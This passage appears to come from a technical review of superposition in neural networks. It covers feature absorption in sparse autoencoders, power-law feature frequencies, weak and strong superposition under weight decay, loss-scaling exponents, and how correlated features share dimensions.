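The preference for few active latents also changes how often a latent fires. Suppose one latent responds to animals and another to dogs. On a text about dogs, the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent if the dog latent also encodes that a dog is an animal. The animal latent then fires less often than the animal feature occurs. This is called absorption. Autoencoders can also merge features that often occur together into one latent.

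A feature with several dimensions may instead be split among many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that extra latents reduced the loss slightly by covering ever smaller arcs. One common feature is then counted as many rare ones. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, the benefit stopped at about two latents per dimension.

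Training itself may produce unequal frequencies. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* suggests that latents that happen to respond strongly at the start receive more updates and become useful on more tokens. It also gives evidence that the inequality reflects the data as well. When the number of tokens each latent could fire on was fixed in advance, Zipf-distributed quotas recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas. This is good evidence against equal frequencies, but comparing two distributions cannot identify the exponent.

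Synthetic data can show how well autoencoders recover features under favourable conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. None of the five types of autoencoder they tested recovered the features perfectly, although every feature was a fixed direction by construction. Training autoencoders on such data with several known exponents would show how much the exponent of the latents differs from that of the true features.

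Michaud and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the exponent, though they call it highly speculative. If larger language models improve by learning ever rarer features, we can infer how quickly feature frequencies decline from how quickly loss falls with model size. Published rates would imply exponents between 1.07 and 1.34, a steeper decline than in Gemma Scope.

### What the autoencoders show about importance

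Peter and Søgaard also measured each latent's mean squared activation, which fell with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. This is the closest available measurement to importance, but it corresponds to p_i I_i in the toy model rather than to I_i alone. Mean squared activation is the latent's firing frequency, p_i, multiplied by its average squared value when active. The second factor corresponds to I_i because rescaling all features to the same range of active values, as in the toy model, turns each feature's squared scale into a weight on its error (derived here).

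The exponents for this product are only slightly larger than those for frequency, which would suggest that importance falls slowly with frequency rank. But the comparison is loose because each curve ranks the latents by the quantity it plots.

When Peter and Søgaard kept only part of a dictionary, choosing latents by mean squared activation gave a lower reconstruction error at every size than choosing the most frequent ones, so frequency does not capture everything that matters for reconstruction. But reconstruction error weights all directions in the network's activations equally, while the language model may depend on some much more than others. Across their autoencoders, how well an autoencoder reconstructed activations had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well it preserved the language model's performance.

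### Exponents and cut-offs for a toy model

All these measurements probably miss the rarest features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably occur in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would fire only 0.1 times on average in Peter and Søgaard's sample. Token counts do not help either, because these people's names usually consist of several more common tokens.

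Researchers have chosen quite different power-law exponents for synthetic data. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) used 1.1, citing Zipf's law, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* varied the exponent from 0 to 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set it to 0.5, with frequencies from 0.4 down to 0.0005. The highest frequency is 800 times the lowest, but a pure power law with exponent 0.5 would fall only 128-fold over 16,384 features. An 800-fold fall over that many features corresponds to an average exponent of about 0.69, which is within the range measured in Gemma Scope.

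The exponent and the cut-offs together determine how many features a pure power law needs (calculated here):

| Exponent α | Features needed from p = 0.4 to 0.0005 | Features needed from p = 0.4 to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 640,000 | 160 billion |
| 0.7 | 14,000 | 100 million |
| 1 | 800 | 400,000 |
| 1.2 | 260 | 47,000 |

Small toy models therefore cannot combine a shallow exponent with a realistic range of frequencies. The measurements suggest the following settings:

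- **Exponent:** 0 as a control, then 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.2. At least one version should have a steeper tail, since both tokens and latents depart from a straight line there.
- **Upper cut-off:** 0.4 in one version and close to 1 in another. The second would show whether networks drop features that are almost always active.
- **Lower cut-off:** about 0.0005 for the main comparison, with a separate group of features at one in a million. The smaller models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* trained on about 41 million inputs, so a feature this rare would have been active only about 41 times.

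Changing the exponent can also change the average number of active features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which tests autoencoders on synthetic data with four exponents, sets this average to 60, then caps each feature's probability of being active at 1. With 10,000 features, the cap lowers the average to about 51 at α = 1 and 23 at α = 1.5 (calculated here). Rescaling the probabilities after the cap avoids this.

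No measured exponent is available for importance. Equal importances are the simplest starting point because they isolate the effect of frequency. A second set of runs could use importances that fall as a power law with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, assigned to features in order of frequency, in reverse order and at random, as in Jain's pairings.

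## What happens to the three outcomes under power-law frequencies?

When feature frequencies fall as a power law, a network may ignore the rare features in the tail or let them share dimensions. Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can determine which happens. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore demonstrated this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They mainly measured how the toy model's loss falls as its width grows, because they wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power of model size. Their trained weights also show which features the network keeps.

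### The data and the weight-decay setting

The network is the ReLU output model of Elhage and colleagues, with equal importance for all features. The frequency of feature i is

p_i = E i^(−α) / Σ_j j^(−α)

so feature 1 is the most frequent, and α = 0 gives equal frequencies. The frequencies add up to E, the average number of active features per input, which the authors call activation density and set to 1 in most runs. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2.

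Liu, Liu and Gore trained two sets of networks:

- The small networks have n = 1,000 features and six widths from 10 to 100. They cover 17 exponents from α = 0 to α = 2 and ten weight-decay settings from −1 to 1.
- The large networks have n = 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They cover three frequency curves: a power law with α = 1.2, an exponential decline proportional to e^(−i/400), and a linear decline proportional to n − i.

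With a suitable positive weight decay, the network represents about m features and ignores the rest, a regime called weak superposition. A negative weight decay makes the weights grow instead of shrink, and the network then represents nearly all features, which is called strong superposition. The large networks used a weight decay of 0.1 for the weak case and −1 for the strong one. Weight decay applied only to the feature directions, not to the biases.

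### Weak superposition keeps the most frequent features

In the weak regime, the lengths of the directions cluster near 0 and near 1, so a threshold of 1/2 separates ignored features from represented ones. About m features are represented, and they are the most frequent ones. This is close to the linear model's solution, in which the top m features have dedicated dimensions.

The loss then comes almost entirely from the ignored features. An ignored rare feature contributes its frequency times the average square of its active values, which is 4/3 for values between 0 and 2. If the network keeps exactly the first m features, the loss is

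L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

For a power law, an integral approximates the sum:

Σ_{i>m} i^(−α) ≈ (m^(1−α) − n^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

If α is above 1 and n is very large, the second term in the numerator becomes negligible and the loss is proportional to m^(−(α−1)), a power law whose exponent is one less than the data's. At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

The sum over ignored features is proportional to e^(−m/400) for the exponential frequency curve and to (1 − m/n)² for the linear one, so neither gives a power law. The table shows the share of all feature activations that comes from ignored features if a network with 10,240 features keeps exactly the top m (calculated for this report).

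| Width m | Power law, α = 1.2 | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 29% | 85% | 99% |
| 256 | 18% | 53% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 10% | 8% | 81% |

Under the power law, a small network already captures half the activations because a few features account for so many of them, but further width adds little. Under the exponential curve, the loss barely changes until the width is comparable to 400, and then it falls quickly.

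The exponent α − 1 also applies only when there are far more features than dimensions. For the power law in the table, the local slope of the loss on a log-log plot is 0.31 at m = 64 and 0.54 at m = 1,024 (derived here), well above the limiting value of 0.2. At α = 1 or below, there is no limiting exponent, because the loss depends on the total number of features however many there are. With 1,000 features and α = 1, increasing the width from 10 to 100 halves the ignored share, from 61% to 31%. With a million features, the same increase would reduce the share only from 80% to 64%.

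Liu, Liu and Gore found that the trained networks agreed with this account when they used the number of features each network actually represented. The assumption that a network represents exactly the first m features was less reliable. Among the small networks, those with a weight decay near 0.5 came closest to meeting it. Smaller values did not always eliminate superposition, and larger ones removed features that would have had their own dimension. With α above 1 and weight decay near 1, networks could represent fewer than m features, and the number represented could stop increasing with width.

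### Strong superposition grades features by rank

With negative weight decay and the same frequencies, every direction instead has a length near 1, but the lengths still form two groups. The more frequent features have lengths above 1, and the rarer ones have lengths slightly below 1.

The first group is much larger than m. Its size is close to m²/2 until that number exceeds n. This is roughly the largest number of directions in m dimensions that can all have the same small overlap with each other, apart from its sign. For directions of length 1, the squared overlap in such an arrangement is

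(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

where N is the number of directions. If N is much larger than m, this is about 1/m, so a typical overlap has size 1/√m. The trained directions in the first group had almost exactly this mean squared overlap, and when frequencies were not too unequal, their overlaps varied less than those of random directions.

The rarer features have larger overlaps among themselves. In some networks their mean squared overlap was close to 1 and hardly fell with width, so many of their directions were nearly parallel or nearly opposite. Even when a rare feature has a direction and a length near 1, therefore, the network may be unable to tell it apart from other rare features.

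For n = 1,000 and m = 39, the two regimes look roughly like this:

| Frequency rank | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | Dedicated | Shared, small overlaps |
| 40 to about 760 | Ignored | Shared, small overlaps |
| Above about 760 | Ignored | Shared, larger overlaps |

The sharp boundary at rank 760 is a simplification. Liu, Liu and Gore suspect that the space a feature occupies shrinks continuously as the feature becomes rarer. Similarly, when the quadratic model was extended to unequal frequencies, capacity was nearly proportional to frequency among equally important shared features.

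A feature at rank 500 has the same frequency and importance in both columns, but the network does not represent it in one and represents it in a dimension shared with other features in the other. A phase diagram whose only axes are sparsity and relative importance cannot show this difference, so the experimenter has to hold regularisation constant or add it as a third axis.

### Why the loss falls as 1/m

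The small overlaps also explain how the loss depends on the width m. When a single feature is active, overlaps of size 1/√m produce false outputs of about that size. A negative bias of similar size removes most of them but lowers the correct output by about the same amount. Both errors are of order 1/√m, so their squares are of order 1/m, and doubling the width halves the loss.

This argument does not depend on the frequency exponent α as long as the features with small overlaps dominate the loss. Results from the large networks support the argument. In the strong regime, the fitted width exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the linear decline. The last two fits leave out the two narrowest networks.

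Guo and colleagues later obtained the same dependence on width without any weight decay. For equal frequencies, and a network wide enough to represent every feature, their calculation gives an average loss per feature of

L ≈ (2σ² E² / (mn)) ln(n/E)

where σ² is the variance of the active values. The logarithm arises because the bias has to suppress false outputs from a large number of inactive features. Their trained networks followed this formula in the limit it assumes, where many features are active on each input but these are still a small fraction of the total.

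The two studies disagree about how the loss depends on activation density, E. Liu, Liu and Gore found a loss roughly proportional to E in networks with α = 1 and E between 1 and about 7.5. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the loss is nearly proportional to E², which they say matches an earlier calculation by Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger. The results may differ because the studies cover different ranges of E. When about one feature is active at a time, most errors come from a single feature causing false outputs, and these errors become more frequent in proportion to E. When many features are active, each also receives noise from all the others. The loss falls as 1/m in both studies, so they disagree only about the coefficient.

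### Steeper frequencies and the fitted rule

When α is large, the loss falls faster than 1/m. For the small networks in the strong regime, Liu, Liu and Gore summarise the width exponent as

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

so the exponent is 1 up to α = 1.5 and reaches 2 at α = 2. They present this as an observation, since they did not solve the model.

They derive the second term from the rare features. If about m²/2 features have small overlaps, and the error in every rarer feature does not fall with width at all, the rare features contribute a loss proportional to

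Σ_{i>m²/2} i^(−α) ∝ m^(−2(α−1))

This is the weak-regime calculation with m²/2 in place of m, which doubles the exponent.

The argument explains where the two exponents come from, but not why the measured exponent is the larger one. If one part of the loss falls as 1/m and another as m^(−2(α−1)), the part that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, so the exponent should be the smaller of the two. At α = 1.2, the loss from rare features should eventually dominate, giving an exponent of 0.4, yet the measured exponent is about 1. Either the errors of rare features must also fall with width, or these networks were too small for the slower term to dominate. At α = 2, the loss from frequent features should dominate, giving an exponent of 1, yet the measured loss falls faster.

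The authors suggest that in the steep case, training may give the most frequent features especially small overlaps, which shrink faster than average as the network widens. Since those features account for most activations, the total loss can then fall faster than 1/m.

They also tested networks with widths from 50 to 150. The rare group should be absent at these widths, since it should disappear once m²/2 exceeds n, which for 1,000 features happens at a width of about 45. The exponent was still about 1 for α below 1.5. Above that it rose, but stayed below the second branch's 2(α − 1). The rule therefore describes the tested range of widths better than it predicts the behavior of much wider networks. The flat branch is more reliable, and it covers the exponents near 1 found for tokens and the shallower ones found for autoencoder latents.

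### Why a fixed cost removes the tail

Positive weight decay acts much like the penalty on large weights that made storing nothing optimal for very rare features in the two-feature network. With many features of unequal frequency, a penalty λ‖W_i‖² removes only the rarest. Suppose the network is wide enough for interference to be negligible. The terms that involve feature i are then approximately

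(4/3) p_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + λ‖W_i‖²

and the best squared length (derived here) is

‖W_i‖² = 1 − 3λ/(8p_i)

or zero if this is negative. The network ignores every feature with a frequency below 3λ/8, even if there is space for it. When all frequencies are equal, the penalty either keeps every feature or removes every feature. Under a power law, it cuts the list off at rank

(8p_1/(3λ))^(1/α)

With 10,240 features, α = 1.2 and E = 1, the most frequent feature is active on 21% of inputs. A penalty of λ = 0.0001 keeps about the 1,300 most frequent features, and λ = 0.001 keeps about the top 190. If the same activations were spread equally over all features, the smaller penalty would keep all 10,240 and the larger would keep none.

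These numbers are not predictions of the cut-off in the experiments. Liu, Liu and Gore used the optimiser AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step and rescales the gradients of the loss, so their weight-decay setting is not the λ in this formula. In both cases, the cut-off occurs because a rarely active feature contributes little to the loss, so its gradients do little to counteract the shrinkage.

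Interference behaves differently from a fixed cost. A feature can have its own negative bias, and a rarer feature can afford a more negative one, because the bias distorts its output less often. Applying the loss formula of Guo and colleagues to one feature at a time gives an interference cost of roughly

(2E/(3m)) p_i ln(1/p_i)

for active values between 0 and 2 (derived here). Storing the feature avoids a loss of 4p_i/3, so it pays when

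m > (E/2) ln(1/p_i)

The frequency p_i cancels except inside the logarithm. If a feature becomes a thousand times rarer, the network needs only about 3.5E more dimensions to store it. The factor of 1/2 is unreliable because the formula assumes little noise, and the noise is considerable at this threshold. The weak dependence on frequency should be more reliable. It implies that a network without weight decay can represent a very long tail of rare features, whereas a fixed penalty removes every feature below a certain frequency, however wide the network is.

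### Power-law frequencies without weight decay

Without weight decay, a network can still ignore rare features if it is narrow enough. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 features, with ten active on average and frequencies that fell as a power law with a moderate exponent. At small widths, the lengths again formed one group near zero and another well above it, and more frequent features were more likely to be in the second group. As the width increased, features joined the second group roughly in order of frequency until the network represented all of them.

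More uneven frequencies leave more features unrepresented at a given width but lower the loss. The condition above implies that a steeper power law requires a wider network, because a larger exponent makes the last features rarer when the average frequency is fixed. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the extra space that frequent features receive. A calculation that treated all represented features alike could reproduce the increase in required width but not the lower loss.

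The two studies report opposite relationships between a feature's frequency and the length of its direction. In the strong regime of Liu, Liu and Gore, the most frequent features have the longest directions. Guo and colleagues find that length decreases with frequency among represented features, as their expansion for small differences in frequency predicts. Their published example uses an exponent of 0.2, which gives a much flatter frequency distribution than in most of the earlier runs, and no weight growth. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Training networks at both exponents, with and without weight growth, would show which one matters. Until then, the length of a direction is a poor guide to how well a network represents a frequent feature.

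### The comparison with language models

Liu, Liu and Gore compared the 1/m prediction with four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They used the language-model head, the final matrix that gives each possible next token a score, in place of the toy model's W. This matrix has one row per token, so they treated each token as a feature and the vocabulary size as n.

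They report three observations:

- Every row has a length clearly above zero, and there are far more tokens than dimensions. By the criterion from the toy model, the heads are in strong superposition.
- The mean squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/m, although the data are noisy and the authors did not fit a line.
- The loss on four text collections falls with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

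For the last result, they fitted the formula

L = C/m^(α_m) + L_0

with the same C and α_m for all models, and a separate constant L_0 for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constant represents loss that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. They also converted a published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from parameters to width, which gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Language models train with cross-entropy and not squared error, but the authors argue that for small overlaps the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width is also proportional to the squared overlaps.

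Token frequencies fall with an exponent near 1, so the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1 in the strong regime. In the weak regime, the loss would fall much more slowly and would not follow a power law. The fitted exponent is clearly closer to the prediction for the strong regime.

The match depends on treating tokens as features, which the authors call a "naive mapping" in their conference slides. Features need not correspond to tokens or words, and a language model may have far more features than tokens. The overlaps can all be small only if m²/2 exceeds n, where m is the model's width and n is the number of features. That requires a width of about 316 for 50,000 tokens but about 4,500 for ten million features, and many of the models in the comparison are narrower than 4,500.

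The first two observations are also weak evidence for the mechanism. A row with non-zero length shows that the token has a direction, but not how well the model can distinguish that token from others. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so finding that value does not show that training arranged the rows to reduce interference.

Depth creates a further problem because wider language models usually have more layers, so a fit that uses only width attributes some of the benefit of depth to width. The number of parameters grows roughly as width squared times depth, and Liu, Liu and Gore found that it grows as width to the power 2.52. Depth therefore increases approximately as the square root of width. In the later slides, they fit width and depth separately and obtain exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Expressed in terms of width, the depth term falls with an exponent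 of about 0.6 (calculated here). A mixture of 0.98 and 0.6 could produce the original 0.91, so the separate fit brings the width exponent closer to the prediction.

Even an exponent of exactly 1 would not show that superposition is the cause, because an older explanation also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. In that explanation, many neurons perform the same task with independent errors, which average out as the number of neurons grows. Liu, Liu and Gore regard this as a different limit, with too many neurons for the task instead of too few dimensions for the features. Shi and colleagues similarly object that the measurements support one interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify what controls the loss in the rest of the network. They propose testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

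A different kind of experiment, cited by Guo and colleagues, may help here. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow student networks to imitate a language model. Below a certain width, the students' loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features. This width depended on feature statistics as the toy model predicts.

The studies that provide support from within the toy model are not fully independent of one another. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore also co-wrote the study by Guo and colleagues, and a third that examines training time instead of width.

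### When frequency and importance follow separate power laws

The third study, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives frequency and importance separate exponents, unlike the width experiments. A fixed "teacher" multiplies each of 1,024 input features by a coefficient, and a "student" network learns to produce the same outputs. Feature i has frequency proportional to i^(−a) and teacher coefficient i^(−b), with one feature active on average.

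Chen and colleagues call the coefficient "channel importance". Like v_i in the quadratic model, it multiplies the target rather than the squared error, so the equivalent importance in the original toy model would be I_i = i^(−2b).

Without superposition, the student has one dimension per feature and no ReLU or bias. It learns the features independently, and each coefficient approaches its target at a speed proportional to the feature's frequency. By time t, the student has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/a). Features beyond that rank still contribute nearly their full loss, proportional to i^(−(a+2b)). Summing over them gives

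L ∝ t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

provided that a + 2b is above 1. The trained students followed this prediction closely.

In this set-up, frequency alone determines when the student learns a feature, while the coefficient affects only how much loss remains until then. A weight I_i in the loss would also scale the gradient, so feature i would approach its target at a speed proportional to p_iI_i, and the exponent would be (a+2b−1)/(a+2b) (derived here). At a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, that is 0.52 instead of 1. The published exponents therefore do not carry over directly to a toy model with power-law importance.

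To study superposition, Chen and colleagues reduced the width to between 32 and 512. They compressed the input with a fixed matrix of random unit vectors and trained only a square matrix between compression and readout and the output biases added before a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell approximately as 1/t for every combination of a and b they tested. The table gives the exponents their formula predicts without superposition (calculated here), for comparison with the exponent of 1 found with superposition.

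| Frequency exponent a | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The paper describes the change as a universal acceleration of up to ten times. The tenfold figure comes from the top left corner, and at b = 0.5 the exponent does not change. Other frequency curves can even favour the student without superposition. When frequencies fall linearly to zero, the same theory gives an exponent of 2.

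Chen and colleagues attribute the common exponent to mixing. Random compression spreads each feature over all dimensions, so every weight of the student receives signals from both frequent and rare features. In their plots, the losses of individual features fall together under superposition, whereas without it the frequent features improve first. At one point midway through training, the student without superposition had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features, while the compressed student was making progress on all of them.

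Mixing cannot be the whole explanation. If the student had 1,024 dimensions and the compression matrix only rotated the input, every feature would still be spread over all dimensions. But without a ReLU, the outputs would evolve exactly as they would without the rotation (derived here), so the student would still learn the features one after another. The overlaps between directions must therefore matter, and the nonlinearity probably does too. The paper's linear calculations suggest why learning speeds become more equal, but the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and bias, and the paper does not establish why. Its comparison changes the width, directions, ReLU and bias all at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

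The fixed directions also limit what the study can show about ignored features, since no direction can shrink to zero. In a supplementary experiment with a = 1.1 and b = 0, Chen and colleagues trained the directions as well. The exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, and the loss improved only slightly. Chen and colleagues do not report whether any directions shrank to zero.

The compressed students' final loss fell as a power of their width, with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 between widths of 32 and 512 (a = 1.1, b = 0). Chen and colleagues regard this as consistent with the earlier 1/m result, although an exponent of 1 is well outside the stated error. Part of the difference may come from the small number of features. Between these widths, the smallest possible mean squared overlap of 1,024 directions falls 31-fold, an average exponent of 1.24 (calculated here), while 1/m falls only 16-fold.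 The same correction gives an exponent of about 1.04 for the small networks of Liu, Liu and Gore, whose widths stay further below the number of features.

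## What happens when features are not independent?

The power-law experiments varied how often each feature occurs but still sampled every feature independently. Features of real data are rarely independent. A text that mentions January is more likely than most to mention February, and a passage of Python code is unlikely to be romantic fiction. Dependence matters for the phase diagram because an antipodal pair produces errors only when both of its features are active. The earlier formulas used p_1p_2 as the probability that both are active, which is correct only for independent features.

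### Replacing p_1p_2 with a joint frequency

Let q be the joint frequency, the probability that both features are active on the same input. The results in this subsection are derived here unless a source is named. Suppose the two features have the same frequency p and importances 1 and r, with r at most 1, and that their active values are still independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The loss of the antipodal pair becomes

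L_share = q(1 + r)/6

and with q = p² this is the earlier formula. The loss from dropping the second feature is still r(p/3 − p²/4), so sharing wins when

q/p < r(4 − 3p) / (2(1 + r))

The left side is how often one feature is active given that the other is. For rare features, the right side is close to 2r/(1 + r).

If the features are independent, the conditional frequency equals p, so making both features rarer eventually leads them to share a dimension. But if the conditional frequency stays fixed as p falls, both losses shrink in proportion to p, and extra sparsity barely helps. At r = 0.2, for example, sharing is better only when the conditional frequency is below about 1/3, so two features that are each active half the time the other is active should not form an antipodal pair, however rare they are.

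In the two extreme cases, sparsity does not decide the outcome at all:

- **The features never co-occur (q = 0).** The antipodal pair restores every input exactly, so the features should share the dimension at any frequency and any relative importance.
- **The features always co-occur (q = p).** The antipodal pair has a loss of p(1 + r)/6, which is higher than the loss from dropping the second feature at every frequency.

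Features that often occur together have a better option, which is to point in the same direction. McGrath's "confused feature" solution, W = [1/√2, 1/√2] with zero bias, does this by merging the two features into their average. Its loss is

L_merge = (1 + r)(p/6 − q/8)

It is lower than the antipodal loss when q/p exceeds 4/7, for any r. The earlier threshold for independent features, p = 4/7, is therefore a special case.

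The table gives the losses for two equally important features that are each active on 10% of inputs.

| Conditional frequency q/p | Drop one | Antipodal pair | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 1 (always together) | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

If two features have any positive correlation, completely ignoring one of them is never the best solution. Tilting its direction slightly towards the stored feature lets the stored feature help predict it, and for a small enough tilt this gain exceeds the added interference. For a rare extra feature with r = 0.1 that occurs with the first feature half the time, the best angle is only about 2°, so an experimenter would probably still record the extra feature as "ignored".

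When the frequencies differ, the earlier sharing condition still applies if p_1 is replaced by the probability that feature 1 is active given that feature 2 is. In one earlier example, an extra feature with a tenth of its partner's importance could not share with a partner active on 30% of inputs, because the limit was 18%. It can share if the partner is active on only 5% of the inputs where the extra feature occurs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of what individual neurons respond to, suggests that in language models even important and common features probably have rare, anticorrelated features that could share space with them.

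They also distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the network must avoid outputting the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active. For independent features, as p falls, only simultaneous interference shrinks faster than the benefit of storing a feature, so they conclude that it mostly determines whether features share dimensions. But alternating interference matters once positive overlaps are unavoidable, as in the pentagon.

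### Experiments with correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues tested both extremes of correlation in small networks. In a correlated set, all features are zero with probability S, and otherwise all are active, with independent values. In an anticorrelated set, all features are zero with probability S, and otherwise exactly one, chosen at random, is active. Each feature in an anticorrelated pair is therefore active half as often as a feature in a correlated pair with the same S.

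In two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each pair at right angles when there were two correlated pairs, and in opposite directions when there were two anticorrelated pairs. With three correlated pairs, there was no room for every pair to be orthogonal, and the six features, unlike six independent ones, formed a hexagon in which correlated features were neighbours.

Elhage and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the network makes correlated features orthogonal if possible, places them side by side if not, and merges them if there is too little space even for that. It represents a merged pair by its principal component, (a + b)/√2, the single direction that captures most of the pair's variation, and discards the difference between the two features.

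The losses derived here for two correlated pairs in two dimensions show why sparsity affects which arrangement has the lowest loss. Placing each feature opposite one from the other pair makes the members of each pair orthogonal and gives a total loss of 2p²/3. Placing each feature opposite its own partner gives 2p/3, and merging each pair gives p/6. The orthogonal arrangement therefore has the lowest loss of the three when p is below 1/4, and merging does when p is above 1/4.

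Elhage and colleagues observed a similar change, in several steps, when they varied the frequency of three correlated pairs:

| Frequency 1 − S | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 0.5 | Closest to principal component analysis |

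The three pairs of features have identical statistics, but over part of the range the network merges only some of them. Merging one pair frees space for the others, so a feature's own frequency, importance and correlations do not always determine how the network represents it.

In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis, so features within a set hardly interfered with each other even though the network as a whole was in superposition. One arrangement with this property (derived here) places each feature opposite one from the other set. The network then reconstructs every input on which only one set is active, even when all ten features in that set are active. The error depends on which features are active together, which cannot be determined from the average number of active features.

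Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks behave the same way, researchers could treat features as orthogonal within a suitable subset of inputs. This would justify using standard methods such as principal component analysis on that subset, although superposition generally makes them unreliable.

Correlations also determine which features share dimensions. When features are independent and otherwise identical, any of them can be paired with any other, so two training runs may choose different pairs. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained ten small classifiers for each setting and compared the angles between class directions across networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the angles in different networks had an average correlation of 0.18 when inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when inputs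 were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when inputs had a global correlation structure. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the corresponding values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Correlating inputs in pairs had much less effect in the larger networks, probably because it doesn't determine how different pairs are arranged relative to each other.

### Correlations taken from real text

The sets in these experiments were artificial and extreme. Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took the correlations from text instead. Each input to their network has a 1 for every word in a fixed vocabulary that appears in a passage and a 0 for every word that doesn't, so a feature is the presence of a word. The network is again an autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer and a ReLU at the output. Most of the experiments use passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

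Interference can improve a reconstruction, an effect called constructive interference. For example, the network hardly reconstructed the word "Beatles" when it was the only active feature. On real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words, such as the surnames of the band's members, contributed to the output for "Beatles". The reconstruction was better in context than in isolation for 81% of the validation passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false output.

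The network combines two mechanisms that appeared separately in the experiments with independent features: positive overlaps supply evidence for a word, and the bias removes that evidence when it is too weak. This makes the network reconstruct words poorly in unusual contexts. When "Christmas" occurred alone, its output reached only 0.2 instead of 1, even though the word is common enough to have a long direction. It needed words such as "December" to raise its output. *Spectral Superposition* draws a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, where features share dimensions because the data make it natural.

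The months of the year are an example of such an arrangement. In WikiText, January co-occurs more often with February and December than with August. The principal components of these co-occurrences placed the months on a circle in calendar order, and the learned directions formed the same circle. When all the months were active, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled, so a list of months did not produce a false "Christmas".

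Circles can form without correlated inputs, so a circle alone does not prove that correlations produced it. Prieto and colleagues also found circles in networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task in which the inputs are uncorrelated. Those networks use the sine and cosine of an angle to compute the answer, so their circles reflect the calculation.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues define features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature and a single decoder can recover all the features to a chosen accuracy. The superposition is linear if a linear decoder can reach that accuracy, and non-linear if the decoder needs a nonlinearity to reach it. To test for linear superposition, they froze the trained network and used its hidden vectors to train a new decoder without a ReLU. For the features representing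 months, this decoder explained 98% of the variance, although no two months had orthogonal directions.

They then applied the test to the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using half of a word's variance as the threshold. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. Together these are nearly six times the number of dimensions, so the network depends heavily on its ReLU even though the data are strongly correlated.

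The threshold of one half is easy to interpret for two features of equal variance in one dimension. The table gives the values (derived here) for feature 2 under each arrangement, where ρ is the correlation between the features.

| Arrangement | Squared length | Overlap sum | Capacity | Variance explained by best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 dedicated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 ignored, feature 1 dedicated | 0 | no meaning | 0 | ρ² |
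| Antipodal pair | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 + ρ)/2 |

For any positive correlation, a merged feature is above the threshold and an antipodal one is below it. A dedicated feature is also above it, and trained directions are seldom exactly orthogonal, so the overlap condition does little to exclude features that are almost dedicated. The 522 frequent words would fit in 800 dimensions without overlapping, so some of them may have nearly dedicated dimensions while others depend on correlated words, and the count alone does not distinguish the two.

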